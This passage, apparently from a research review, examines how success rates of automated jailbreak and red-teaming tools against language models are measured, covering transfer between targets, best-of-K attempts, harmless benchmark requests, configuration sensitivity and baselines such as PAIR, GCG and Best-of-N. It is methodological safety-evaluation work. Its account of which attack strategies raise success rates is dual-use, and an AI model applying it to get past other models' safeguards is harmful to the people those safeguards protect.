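| gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 84% | 87% |

The attacker trained on Qwen, the weakest of the three targets, has a success rate of 91% on Qwen but averages only 42% on the other two. The paper compares this with 72% for the attacker trained on gpt-oss and concludes that training on stronger targets produces attacks that generalise better. But the 72% includes results on Qwen, which is easy for any of the attackers to break. On Llama, which neither attacker trained on, the attacker trained on gpt-oss reaches 57% and the one trained on Qwen reaches 41%. The conclusion still holds, but the advantage is about 16 points rather than 30.

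The Qwen-trained attacker also did about twice as well as the untrained one on both of the stronger targets, so some of what it learned on a weak model carried over. How much carries over depends on the details of training. TRACE has an optional penalty for turns that draw a refusal. Adding it raised the Qwen-trained attacker's success rate on Qwen from 88.5% to 92.1% but cut its success rate on gpt-oss from 66.2% to 41.4%. A researcher who tested only on Qwen would have counted the penalty as an improvement.

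Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI also found that attackers trained against a fixed defender became better at beating that defender but did worse against others. Training against many defenders at once helped, because the attacker learned to probe each one for its own weaknesses.

The main evidence on the other side comes from Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*. Their tool gives an attacker model instructions that combine a harmful request with a known tactic, and it learns from the results which combinations to try next. They trained one version to explore widely and another to concentrate on what had already worked, then tested each on a target it hadn't trained on:

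| Version and test target | Random combinations | Trained on the test target | Trained on the other target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploring, Mistral 7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 31.2% |
| Concentrating, Mistral 7B | 25.2% | 56.7% | 55.5% |
| Exploring, Llama 3 70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 18.4% |
| Concentrating, Llama 3 70B | 8.8% | 45.0% | 25.4% |

When tested on Mistral, the versions trained on Llama reached 86% and 98% of the success rate achieved by training on Mistral itself. Llama is the harder target, so these figures are weaker evidence of transfer than they seem. When trained on Mistral and tested on Llama, the exploring version reached 119% of the success rate achieved by training on Llama itself, and the concentrating version reached 56%.

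Retention percentages also overstate what the tool carried over. Random combinations would score 69% by this measure against the exploring version's rate on Mistral. Measured as a share of the gain over random choice, the 86% becomes 54%, the 98% becomes 96%, and the 56% becomes 46%. The comparison also favors the transferred versions because they had finished training before the test began, while the rates for training on the test target cover all 10,000 trials, including early ones when the tool had learned almost nothing. This may explain why one transferred version scored 119%.

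Even so, every transferred version beat random choice, and the two that moved from Mistral to Llama succeeded two to three times as often as random combinations. Zymet and colleagues conclude that training on an easy target can help find weaknesses in a harder one that random search would struggle to find. This is consistent with the competition results, because the competition replayed fixed prompts, whereas this tool carried over a preference for certain combinations and then generated new attacks. Llama 3 70B is also a much easier target than a current frontier model.

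### Similar models share weaknesses

Other properties of a development target matter besides its strength. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) sent the same 10,329 jailbreak prompts to 20 open models and collected ten answers per prompt from each model. They measured a prompt's strength on one model by the average harmfulness score of its ten answers, and tested how well that strength predicted success on another model.

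Angell and colleagues also measured how similar each pair of models was by checking whether both models' internal activations placed the same harmless prompts close together. A jailbreak's strength on one model always predicted its success well on a highly similar model, but only sometimes on a dissimilar one. They then trained some models to imitate another model's answers to harmless prompts. Jailbreaks developed on the imitators transferred better to the imitated model, which suggests that similarity helps cause transfer.

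Attacks also tend to transfer better within a model family. On HarmBench requests, TRACE's Qwen-trained attacker succeeded 64% of the time on the much larger Qwen2.5 72B, but only 43% on gpt-oss-20b and 45% on Llama 3.1 8B. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026), which studies how to choose among existing jailbreaks, also found that small models work well as stand-ins for larger ones in the same family. A weak model can therefore be useful for developing attacks on another model in its family.

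### Unfamiliar goals

An attacker model can overfit to its training goals as well as to its training target. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write attacks for any goal stated in plain language. On the kinds of goal used in training, their best version succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 33.89% for the untrained model, a gain of about 51 points. On goals held back from training, the rates were 29.35% and 20.87%, a gain of about 8.5 points.

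Some of that shrinkage comes from how success was measured. A language model with a rubric judged the familiar goals, while pattern-matching detectors from garak, an open-source vulnerability scanner, judged most or all of the unfamiliar ones. For some unfamiliar goals, both models scored zero because the automatically written instructions had drifted from what the detector was designed to find, and those zeros bring the two averages closer together. Overfitting probably contributed too, since success on some unfamiliar goals peaked early in training while success on familiar goals was still rising.

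Another version of the attacker, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on the unfamiliar goals, a gain of 17 points. Padmakumar and colleagues had picked their best version by its results on familiar goals, so 29.35% is the fair figure for that version. If they had picked it by its score on the unfamiliar goals, those goals could no longer have served as a test.

### Separate targets for development and testing

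Machine-learning researchers keep training data separate from test data because a model can do well on examples it has seen without having learned anything general. Targets need the same separation. Development targets are the models on which researchers design, tune or train a tool, and test targets are the models on which they measure its success rate.

Luck is one reason a tool can score higher on the model it was developed on than on another. Suppose researchers try 20 versions of a tool on one target, with 100 requests each, and every version has a true success rate of 30%. If the runs are independent, the best version will score about 39% on average. Rerunning the winner on fresh requests corrects this error, which is why HarmBench's split into development and test requests helps. But fresh requests can't show whether a tool has become too specialised to one model, as TRACE did with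 its refusal penalty, so researchers also need to test it on a new target.

Keeping the development and test models separate still allows adaptive attacks. A tool can query the test target as often as its attempt budget allows. But researchers break the separation if they look at the results, change the tool, and report a second run on the same target as a test.

A test target from the same family as the development target is only a partial check, because related models share weaknesses. TRACE's mixed attacker has a headline success rate of 87%, but that is an average over three targets, two of which it had trained on. In a cleaner test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from a different family, it succeeded on 78% of HarmBench requests in one attempt. Padmakumar and colleagues used different goals for development and final testing, but they chose their best version partly by its success on Qwen3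 8B and Gemma 3 12B, the same two models they used in the final tests.

A target can also overfit to a tool if its developers train it on that tool's attacks. Wallace and colleagues tried to guard against this by training GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and testing it on the stronger half. They also held back one dataset from each domain and the whole domain of agentic coding. Across these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, whereas it resisted all of the replayed human attacks.

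## How hard the requests are and how many attempts are allowed

A success rate also depends on which requests the evaluator chose and how many times the tool could try each one. Extra attempts add nothing on a request that the target always refuses, and almost nothing on one that it usually answers. But they can make success nearly certain on a request that works once in a hundred tries.

### From one attempt to many

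Let p be the chance that one attempt at a request succeeds, given a particular tool, target and judge. Easy requests have a high p and hard ones a low p. If attempts are independent, each fails with probability 1 − p and all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^K

Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 0.01). With 90 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to about 60%, even though no single attempt is more effective.

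For a whole set of requests, the expected best-of-K rate is the average of this quantity over the requests. Take an invented set of 100, in which 50 never work, 30 work once in a hundred attempts and 20 work three times in ten. The table shows how many the tool can expect to break:

| Requests | p | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
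| 30 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 11.8 | 29.4 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 6.0 | 16.6 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| All 100 | | 6.3% | 18% | 32% | 49% |

The 6.3% one-shot rate isn't enough to work out the later columns. If each of the 100 requests had a 6.3% chance of success on each attempt, 50 attempts would break 96% of them. If six requests always worked and the rest never did, the one-shot rate would be about the same, but 50 attempts would break only those six.

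A few hard requests also control the shape of the average curve in real data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalysed repeated jailbreak attempts on several 2024 models, using 159 HarmBench requests. On any one request, the chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. For most models, the average failure rate across requests fell much more slowly, because attempts on requests with a tiny p kept failing long after the others had succeeded. Llama 3 8B was an exception because the attack succeeded on every request within the budget, so no hard requests were left to slow the curve.

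CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) gives a smaller example. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used prompt injections to try to make an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet carry out five kinds of malicious task. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If each attempt had a 57% chance of success in every scenario, 25 independent attempts would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in each, so the 20% of scenarios where all 25 failed must have been much harder than average.

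The formula fails when attempts aren't independent. A target at temperature 0 gives nearly the same answer every time, so repeating a prompt gains little. With an adaptive tool such as PAIR, p changes from one attempt to the next. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, add that when a user asks ChatGPT to regenerate an answer, the new one may depend on the old ones. A more general version covers these cases. Let hₜ be the chance that attempt t succeeds given that all earlier attempts failed. The chance of success within K attempts is then:

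1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_K)

hₜ can rise if the tool learns from its failures, and it falls if the system starts blocking a suspicious user. The evaluator has to run the attempts because the one-shot rate measures only h₁.

### 392 answers against one

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which Generation Exploitation got 392 attempts per request and GCG got one. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the target's decoding settings, such as temperature. Its developers reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2.

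Generation Exploitation sampled eight answers under each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most promising of the 392, and the judge assessed only that one. GCG ran 500 optimisation steps on each request, and the judge assessed a single answer to the final prompt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent attempts will succeed 98% of the time, so an attack could reach 89% under these rules even if it almost never worked on a given try. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the two rates can't show which attack is more effective. They suggest taking 392 of the 500 prompts that GCG produced during optimisation and counting a success if any of them works.

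That would equalise the number of answers, but GCG would still use more computation, most of it before the target generates an answer. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that each GCG step uses about as much computation as 131 passes of the target over a short prompt. At those settings, 500 steps use dozens of times as much computation as generating 392 answers. Generation Exploitation may well need less computation than GCG, but comparing 89% with 31% doesn't show that.

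Generation Exploitation also claimed that some decoding settings make a model more vulnerable. Its design couldn't separate the effect of a setting from the effect of trying many times, so Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment. They used the same 100 requests but drew 49 answers per request from each setting, then calculated a one-shot rate and a best-of-49 rate for every setting.

On the 13-billion-parameter model, the one-shot rate stayed at around 20% under almost every setting and changed only at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate climbed steadily as the settings became more random. The rates diverged because of how the successes were spread over the requests. Suppose that at a low temperature 20 requests always succeed and 80 never do, while at a high temperature all 100 have a 20% chance. The one-shot rate is 20% at both temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate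 rises from 20% to almost 100%. The real shift was less extreme. At higher temperatures, the chance of success per attempt fell for many requests, but even more requests went from almost no chance to a slightly higher one, and over 49 attempts even a small chance can produce a success.

So the high rates came mostly from combining random settings with many attempts, and a tool that is allowed many attempts has to beat plain repetition of the unmodified request before those rates can be credited to it. The settings may still matter somewhat by themselves, since the one-shot rate rose more clearly with temperature on the 7-billion-parameter version.

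### Requests that shouldn't count

Some requests have a high p because there is nothing wrong with answering them. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests that Chu and colleagues wrote to cover 16 categories of forbidden use. One of the "adult content" requests asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chu and colleagues reported that, without any attack, the requests had success rates of 31% on Llama 2 7B and 52% on Vicuna 7B, and between 80% and 94% in some categories.

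The political category was examined most closely. Of its ten requests, mentioned earlier, one clearly violates OpenAI's policy, seven are borderline and two are harmless. The clear violation is a question about targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages. Chu and colleagues had found it remarkable that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite the policy.

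A common fault was to phrase a request as a question about whether the model could do something forbidden, without including the detail it needed to do it. Llama 3 replied to a request for help producing social media posts for an unnamed campaign with a request for more information. Given a request for talking points in favour of an unspecified policy, it chose single-payer healthcare. Of the ten requests, it refused the only one that was a clear violation. A model that also refused that request but answered the other nine would have an attack success rate of 90%.

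The seven borderline verdicts are open to dispute. Several depend on whether general advice counts as "facilitating" a campaign, and the policy uses that word without defining it precisely. A stricter reader could count all seven as violations, which would make the category look much better, though two of the ten requests would still be harmless.

Harmless requests raise every tool's rate and also hide the differences between tools. If a share h of the requests always succeeds and a tool succeeds on a share r of the rest, its reported rate is:

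h + (1 − h)r

Suppose one tool succeeds on 10% of the harmful requests in a set and another succeeds on 20%. If 30% of the set is harmless and the target answers all of those requests, the published success rates will be 37% and 44%. The second tool's rate is twice the first's on the harmful requests but only about 1.2 times the first's in the published figures.

Uneven difficulty also makes comparisons between categories of harm unreliable. Papers often report that a model is more vulnerable to, say, adult content than to hate speech. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that nobody has calibrated the requests, so those in one category may be much harder than those in the other. The choice of requests for a benchmark, such as the 264 in MLCommons's, therefore partly determines the result.

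Tasks also differ in severity. CAISI's five ranged from sending a harmless email to an untrusted recipient to stealing a user's five largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. Some tasks succeeded much more often than the 57% average and others much less. The file theft had a low success rate, but CAISI warns that it still matters because a single success would do so much damage. Running a malicious script was both likely to succeed and serious. The average doesn't show these differences, so CAISI recommends looking at the rate for each task.

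### A tool's settings are extra attempts

Most tools have settings, such as which instructions the attacker model gets or how many rounds it may use. Papers usually publish the attack success rate for one configuration, often the best. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal propose two additional measures.

The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) shows how far the best configuration stands above the average one:

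VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

It is 0 when all configurations do equally well and close to 1 when only one of them works. Union Coverage (UC) is the share of requests that at least one configuration breaks. If V is the set of configurations, S(v) the set of requests that configuration v breaks and R the full set of requests, then:

UC = |⋃ S(v) over all v in V| / |R|

Their worked case is PAIR against Mistral 7B on 100 HarmBench requests. They combined the three instruction templates that come with PAIR with one, two or three rounds of revision, which made nine configurations:

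| Rounds | Template A | Template B | Template C | At least one template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 19% | 17% | 24% | 48% |
| 2 | 42% | 31% | 47% | 75% |
| 3 | 53% | 55% | 69% | 88% |

The best configuration reaches 69% and the mean of the nine is 39.7%, so VSM is (69 − 39.7)/69, or about 0.42. UC is 88%. Someone who read only the 69% figure would overestimate what a typical configuration achieves and miss the 19 requests that some other configuration broke.

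The gap can be much wider. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal ran an attack called bijection learning in 36 configurations. On Llama 3.1 8B, its best rate was 17% but its UC was 43%. On Mistral 7B, its best rate was 81%, its mean was 16% and its UC was 100%.

Both measures depend on the list of configurations. In the PAIR case, the one-round runs lower the mean. Counting only the three-round runs raises it to 59% and reduces VSM from 0.42 to 0.14, although PAIR itself hasn't changed. Adding configurations can raise UC but not lower it. Readers therefore need the list to interpret either measure, and Maple, Kumar and Tapwal ask researchers to publish it.

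UC also mixes variety with repetition. The 88% figure allows up to nine answers per request, whereas the best configuration gets up to three. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal take the gap as evidence that each template breaks requests the others miss. But the one-round results would look much the same if every request had roughly a 20% chance of breaking under any template and the tool simply got three tries. Three independent events with chances of 19%, 17% and 24% would produce at least one success 49% of the time, and the observed figure is 48%. Running the best template three times on each request would show how much the variety contributes, but the experiment ran each configuration only once.

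### Attackers, defenders and buyers

The obvious objection to these extra figures is that a competent attacker will use the best configuration, so that is the one that matters. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal accept that the best rate is a legitimate description of the threat and want to report the extra figures alongside it. Whether these figures are useful depends on the reader.

An attacker usually has one goal and needs to succeed only once. Someone who wants a particular piece of information cares about how many tries it will take and what they will cost, and has little interest in averages over a hundred requests.

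A defender has to worry about every request that any variant can break. UC comes closer to measuring this than the best rate does, because an attacker whose favourite configuration fails will try another. A defender who can limit the number of attempts, for instance by suspending accounts after repeated refusals, also needs to know the success rate at that limit. A best-of-392 figure exaggerates the danger to a system that cuts users off after ten refusals, if attackers can't simply open new accounts.

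Someone buying a red-teaming tool will probably run it at its default settings with a limited budget, so the rate under those conditions is the most relevant figure. A high VSM means the advertised rate may take a lot of tuning to reach.

Buyers may also want attacks that work reliably. Monteuuis and colleagues count a request as broken only if all k attempts succeed, so the expected rate is the average of p^k. This rate falls as k rises, while the best-of-K rate goes up. In the invented set of 100 requests, the tool breaks 18% if one success in five attempts is enough and 0.05% if all five must succeed. The strict version is too harsh as a measure of danger, but it suits a developer who wants to know whether a patch worked. An attack with a p of 0.3 fails 70% of the time even without a patch, so one failure after the patch is very weak evidence that the patch helped.

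### Counting attempts instead of successes

If a tool eventually gets two models to comply with every request, its success rate is 100% on both, even if one model complied immediately and the other resisted nine attempts. Ehghaghi and colleagues use this example to argue for measuring effort. The evaluation company PRISM Eval also reports the number of attempts needed in its 2025 leaderboard.

Davidov and colleagues define the "time to unsafe sampling" as the number of the first attempt that produces an unsafe answer. If attempts are independent, its average is 1/p, which is about 3 attempts for a request with a p of 0.3 and 100 for one with a p of 0.01. Unlike p, this number still makes sense when attempts depend on each other. But if none of the K attempts in the budget produces an unsafe answer, the evaluator learns only that the number is larger than K. Medical researchers have the same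 problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and Davidov and colleagues use their methods to calculate a lower bound on the number.

Papers that report a simple average have to decide what to do with requests that never succeeded. The choice matters a great deal. These are the averages for the invented set of 100 requests, if the tool stops at its first success:

| Average | Budget of 5 | Budget of 50 |
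| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts on the requests that succeeded | 2.4 | 10.8 |
| Attempts on all requests | 4.5 | 37.5 |
| All attempts divided by the number of successes | 25 | 118 |

With a budget of 50 attempts per request, the same run can be reported as needing 11 attempts (averaged over successes only), 38 (averaged over all requests, with each failure counted as 50) or 118 (total attempts divided by successes). The average over successes only is the most misleading, because a tool can improve it by stopping sooner. Cutting the budget from 50 to 5 lowers this average from 10.8 to 2.4, while the success rate falls from 32% to 18%.

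*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) averages over all requests and counts each failed one as using the full budget. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) reports calls "per successful jailbreak", which could mean the average number of calls among successes or all calls divided by the number of successes. It reports 35.3 calls for PAIR and 26.4 for a related method, TAP. These figures include calls to the attacker model, so they don't count only the target's answers.

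Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, fold the number of calls into the success rate itself. Their reasoning is that every extra call gives a deployed system another chance to notice the attack. A failed request scores 0, and a successful one scores:

1 − 0.2(a/N)²

Here a is the number of calls after the first and N is the most the tool may make. A success on the first call scores 1, and a success that uses the whole budget scores 0.8.

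The results show how much such a measure depends on early stopping. PAIR's rate fell from 17% to 13.6% on Vicuna, from 31% to 24.8% on Mistral and from 60% to 48% on Zephyr. Each drop is exactly a fifth, the largest penalty possible, because PAIR used all 20 iterations on every request. The adjusted rate therefore doesn't show how quickly PAIR succeeds. GCG, with a budget of 250 steps, lost only 15% to 16% of its rate. Because the penalty depends on the share of the budget used, PAIR's 20 calls received a larger penalty than GCG's much longer searches, which seems inconsistent with the aim of counting chances for detection.

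Stopping at the first success saves money, and most evaluators will want to do it. But it doesn't show whether the attack would work again, and if the judge was wrong about that success, the search ends without having found a working attack. Nguyen and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state their stopping rules.

### Success at every budget

Plotting the success rate against the budget avoids most of these problems, because readers can look up whatever budget matters to them. The curve takes little extra work to produce. If a tool stops at its first success, a run with a budget of 50 attempts also shows which requests it would have broken with 5 or 10, as long as it would have made the same early attempts under a smaller budget.

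Evaluators who collect a fixed number of independent answers per request can do better. If c of n answers are successes, the chance that a random selection of K answers includes at least one of them is:

1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K answers from n. If one of 100 answers succeeds, for example, a random 50 of them will include it half the time. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces this estimator to research on code generation. The estimator works only when K is at most n.

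An attack that leads when few attempts are allowed can fall behind when more are allowed. Feng and colleagues ran two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini. ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial text, was ahead with one attempt, but text augmentation, which makes small random changes to a request, had overtaken it by the 15th. At 1,000 attempts, text augmentation had succeeded on 93% of the requests and ADV-LLM on 75%. Nguyen and colleagues also saw two attacks change places when they altered the number and arrangement of attempts. In cases like these, if a paper reports results for only one attempt budget, the choice of budget determines which attack appears stronger.

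How much extra attempts help also depends on the target. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) introduces an attack called JSB and tests it with budgets of 5 to 40 calls. On five open models, its average success rate rose only from 84.4% with 10 calls to 86.8% with 40. On Claude Haiku 5.5, a current commercial model, it rose from 14% with 5 calls to 31% with 40. TAP reached 25% on Haiku with 40 calls. A ranking based on 5 calls would have left out more than half of the requests that JSB could break on Haiku with 40.

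Ehghaghi and colleagues plot success rate against computation instead of the number of attempts, and summarise each curve by the computation an attack needs to reach a 50% success rate. Against Qwen2.5 7B, with up to ten steps, PAIR succeeded on 97% of requests, an attack based on fixed templates on 94% and GCG on 73%. But the template attack needed the least computation to reach 50%, at 23 trillion arithmetic operations, compared with 39 trillion for PAIR and 400 trillion for GCG.

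This measure is better for comparing attacks on one model than for comparing models of different sizes. GCG needed 20 times as much computation to reach 50% on Qwen2.5 7B as on the half-billion-parameter version. But the larger model has about 14 times as many parameters, so each pass through it takes about 14 times as much computation. Most of the increase could therefore come from the extra computation per step rather than from greater resistance. An attacker using a commercial service would pay the provider's prices instead of paying for computation directly, and would risk losing the account.

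Large budgets are expensive to test, so evaluators may run 100 attempts per request and use the results to estimate the success rate at 1,000. Feng and colleagues show that estimating each request's p from the 100 attempts and putting it into the formula underestimates that rate. A request that failed 100 times gets an estimated p of 0, but its true p might be 1 in 500, which would give it an 86% chance of success within 1,000 attempts. For text augmentation on GPT-4.1 mini, this method predicted 77% and the true figure was 93%.

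Their own method assumes that the values of p follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. It then projects the success rate at n attempts to a larger number N:

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) · (n/N)^α

The exponent α comes from the fitted distribution and is small when many requests have a p close to zero. Over 12 combinations of attack, target and judge, the average error at 1,000 attempts fell from 12 percentage points to 1.7. Feng and colleagues also invert the formula to estimate how many attempts an attack needs to reach a given success rate. They predicted that text augmentation would need 466 attempts to break 95% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B, and it needed 484.

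The method depends on the Beta distribution fitting the data well, and sometimes it doesn't. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) tried to use the method to extend its results past 100 attempts. Many of its requests had never succeeded and others succeeded almost every time. The distribution couldn't reproduce this pattern, even with a separate allowance for requests that never work, so the paper draws no conclusions about larger budgets. The method would also fit the invented set of 100 requests poorly. Half of them have a p of exactly zero, so the true rate can never pass 50%, but the formula's prediction climbs towards 100% as N grows.

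## Baselines, from the unmodified request to the best rival tool

A tool may succeed on 60% of requests within 50 attempts largely because the target is weak, the requests are harmless or 50 attempts are allowed. To measure the tool's contribution, evaluators compare it with a baseline, a simpler attack run under the same conditions. Each baseline leaves out something different, so the choice of baseline determines what the comparison measures.

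| Baseline | What a tool's developers can claim if the tool beats it |
| --- | --- |
| Unmodified request, sent once | The tool achieves more than plain asking |
| Unmodified request, sent K times | Its success doesn't come only from the number of attempts |
| Fixed set of known attack prompts | It finds more than the attacks already in circulation |
| Current general model, told to attack | Its training or search adds to what any capable model can do |
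| Best rival tool, tuned and given equal resources | It improves on existing tools |
| Skilled people | It can replace some manual testing |

The baselines usually get stronger from top to bottom, but the order can change with the target.

### The same request, once and fifty times

Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, using 160 requests that included the harmless ones described earlier. They gave each method about 50 attempts per request and counted the request as a success if any attempt worked. Their baseline was the unmodified request sent once, which succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B. Each method's measured difference from the baseline therefore included the effect of its extra attempts.

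Chouldechova and colleagues measured that effect by sending the same 160 requests, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at temperature 2.0. At least one answer passed the judge for 83% of the requests. In the earlier study, the best method, an attack called LAA, had reached 88%, plus or minus four points, and most of the others had stayed below 60%.

The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% figures aren't directly comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues expect the judges to agree on most answers, but they didn't test this. Scoring 50 answers per request also gives a judge many chances to err. If a judge wrongly counted 1% of refusals as successful attacks, then 50 independent attempts per request would appear to succeed on about 40% of requests, even if the model refused every time.

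At an ordinary temperature, 50 repeats would probably have broken fewer requests. The temperature of 2.0 is far above the usual range, and in their other experiment on Llama 2, repetition worked better as the settings became more random. The result shows that someone who controls the model's settings could match most of the published attacks without writing a prompt, but LAA may add more than five points when the operator fixes the temperature.

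When researchers count an attack as successful if any of K attempts works, Chouldechova and colleagues ask them to show that their method clearly beats repeating the plain request K times. They suggest Best-of-N as a stronger version of this baseline. It makes small random changes to the request each time, so the target's answers still vary at temperature 0.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) proves that, for a fixed number of answers, changing the request each time is at least as good as repeating one changed version. Let Q(M) be the chance that M answers to a single randomly changed prompt all fail. Then:

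Q(M) ≥ Q(1)^M

The right-hand side is the chance that M different changes, with one answer to each, all fail. Suppose half of the possible changes work on 20% of answers and the other half never work. Ten answers to one changed prompt succeed at least once 45% of the time, because half of the time the attacker has picked a useless change. Ten different changes with one answer each succeed at least once 65% of the time.

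### Attacks that anyone can download

A tool can outperform repeating the unmodified request and still find nothing new. Many attack prompts are public, and a tester can run a handful of them without an attacker model. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested how much such prompts achieve when every attack gets the same number of answers from the target model. They ran 11 attacks on five models, with 200 HarmBench requests and up to 100 answers per request.

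CodeAttack, a set of eight fixed templates, averaged 91% over the five models. CipherChat, which has five templates, averaged 89%, and Best-of-N averaged 81%. Of the seven attacks that use an attacker model, only ReNeLLM beat CodeAttack, at 99%. TAP averaged 70% and PAIR 61%. On this evidence, most of the more elaborate tools did worse than a short list of known prompts.

The same paper contains a second experiment on newer commercial models, with 100 JailbreakBench requests and at most 20 answers each. It supports a different conclusion:

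| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B, up to 100 answers | GPT-5, up to 20 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, up to 20 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeAttack (8 templates) | 95.5% | 33% | 11% | 11% |
| Best-of-N | 96% | 7% | 2% | 12% |
| TAP | 91.5% | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| ReNeLLM | 99% | 31% | 54% | 21% |

All four attacks look excellent on Llama 3.1 8B. On each commercial model, at least one of the two tools with an attacker model clearly beats both simple baselines, though not always the same one. Known templates and random changes are therefore strong baselines on older targets but much weaker on newer ones, at least with 20 answers.

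The judge and the requests also changed between the experiments, but this probably explains little of the drop. CodeAttack gets eight answers in both experiments, and its rate fell by only 3.5 and 7.5 points on the two gpt-oss models that He and colleagues included both times. The smaller budget is a serious handicap for Best-of-N, which needed 42 answers on average in the first experiment.

Tools that choose among known attacks also need a random-choice baseline. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* compares its learned choice with an attacker who picks uniformly at random from the same set, which isolates the value of choosing well. Learning raised the success rate by up to 37%. Trying every known attack on every request would find everything the set can achieve, but according to the paper, this is too expensive for most people.

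### A general model as attacker

Anyone with access to a capable general-purpose model can describe the goal and ask it for an attack. If this works as well as a specialised tool, the tool's search procedure or training has added nothing. The comparison doesn't mean much unless the general-purpose model is current, because attackers improve as models do.

In this baseline, the model can either write an attack without seeing the target's answers or test drafts on the target and revise them. Wallace and colleagues measured the value of feedback using an internal OpenAI model trained to be helpful without refusing. For the same number of queries to the target, revising one attack based on earlier results worked better than writing independent attacks, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

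This baseline is harder to run well outside the big laboratories because commercial models may refuse to write attacks. That is one reason researchers use open models modified not to refuse. He et al. chose open attacker models partly to avoid the safety filters of commercial ones. If an attacker model refuses half the time, the results reflect its refusals as well as its skill at writing attacks.

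### Tuned rivals

A rival tool's default settings may suit a different target or budget than the new comparison uses. As described earlier, the average PAIR configuration reached about 40% on Mistral 7B, and the best reached 69%. A rival run with an average configuration can therefore lose to a tool that is no better.

*Claudini* (2026) does this more carefully than most papers. It used AI coding agents to write and test new attack algorithms, and compared them with 33 published methods that use the target's gradients or similar searches. The researchers tuned the 25 best published methods with an automatic search that tried 100 settings for each. Every attack then ran with the same amount of computation. On Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the best tuned rival succeeded in 82% of cases and the best agent-written method in 100%.

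This comparison still gave the agent one advantage. The search tuned the rivals on one model, Qwen2.5 7B, while the agent worked on three models in turn and so had more chance to learn something general. The tuned settings did overfit, as they kept improving on the training examples while stalling on new ones. But the extra models can't explain the agent's early lead, because it overtook the best of these settings by its sixth experiment, when it had worked only on Qwen.

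The other main result in *Claudini* is less certain. On a safety classifier, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, the agent's best method succeeded on 80% of 40 requests and the best existing method on 47.5%. The agent's method was chosen from 100 variants because it did best on those same 40 requests, so luck probably raised its score somewhat. The best variant from a second run of the agent, chosen the same way, reached 75%.

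### How a weak baseline flatters a tool

Most comparisons fall short of this standard, often for understandable reasons.

The most common shortcut is to run rival tools at their default settings. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) gives its tool and all rivals the same requests, the same four targets, the same scoring and 300 iterations each, and mostly keeps the rivals' released defaults. Using defaults is a reasonable way to avoid accusations of sabotage, and it makes the test easy to repeat. But a new tool's developers have usually tried several versions of their own method without putting equivalent effort into the rivals. An iteration can also involve far more work in one method than in another.

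Another fault is to treat an adaptive tool's old prompts as the tool itself. GPTFuzzer normally revises its templates after seeing the target's answers, but when Diao and colleagues compared it with their method, AutoRed, they used a ready-made list of GPTFuzzer prompts. AutoRed's prompts were fixed too, and Diao and colleagues hadn't developed them on any of the test models. But AutoRed had the advantage of filtering, because they kept only prompts that their scoring model rated as likely to work on all or nearly all of the six development models. Applying the same filter to the rivals' prompts would show how much of AutoRed's lead comes from the filter and how much from how the prompts were written.

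Diao and colleagues also list StrongREJECT, BeaverTails, HarmfulQA and HarmfulQ as "human red teaming" baselines. Their success rates are all between 0% and 8%, against 29% to 84% for AutoRed. All four consist largely of plain harmful questions, so they are closer to the unmodified-request baseline than to an attack by a skilled person. AutoRed clearly beats such questions, but the comparison can't show whether it would outperform human red-teamers.

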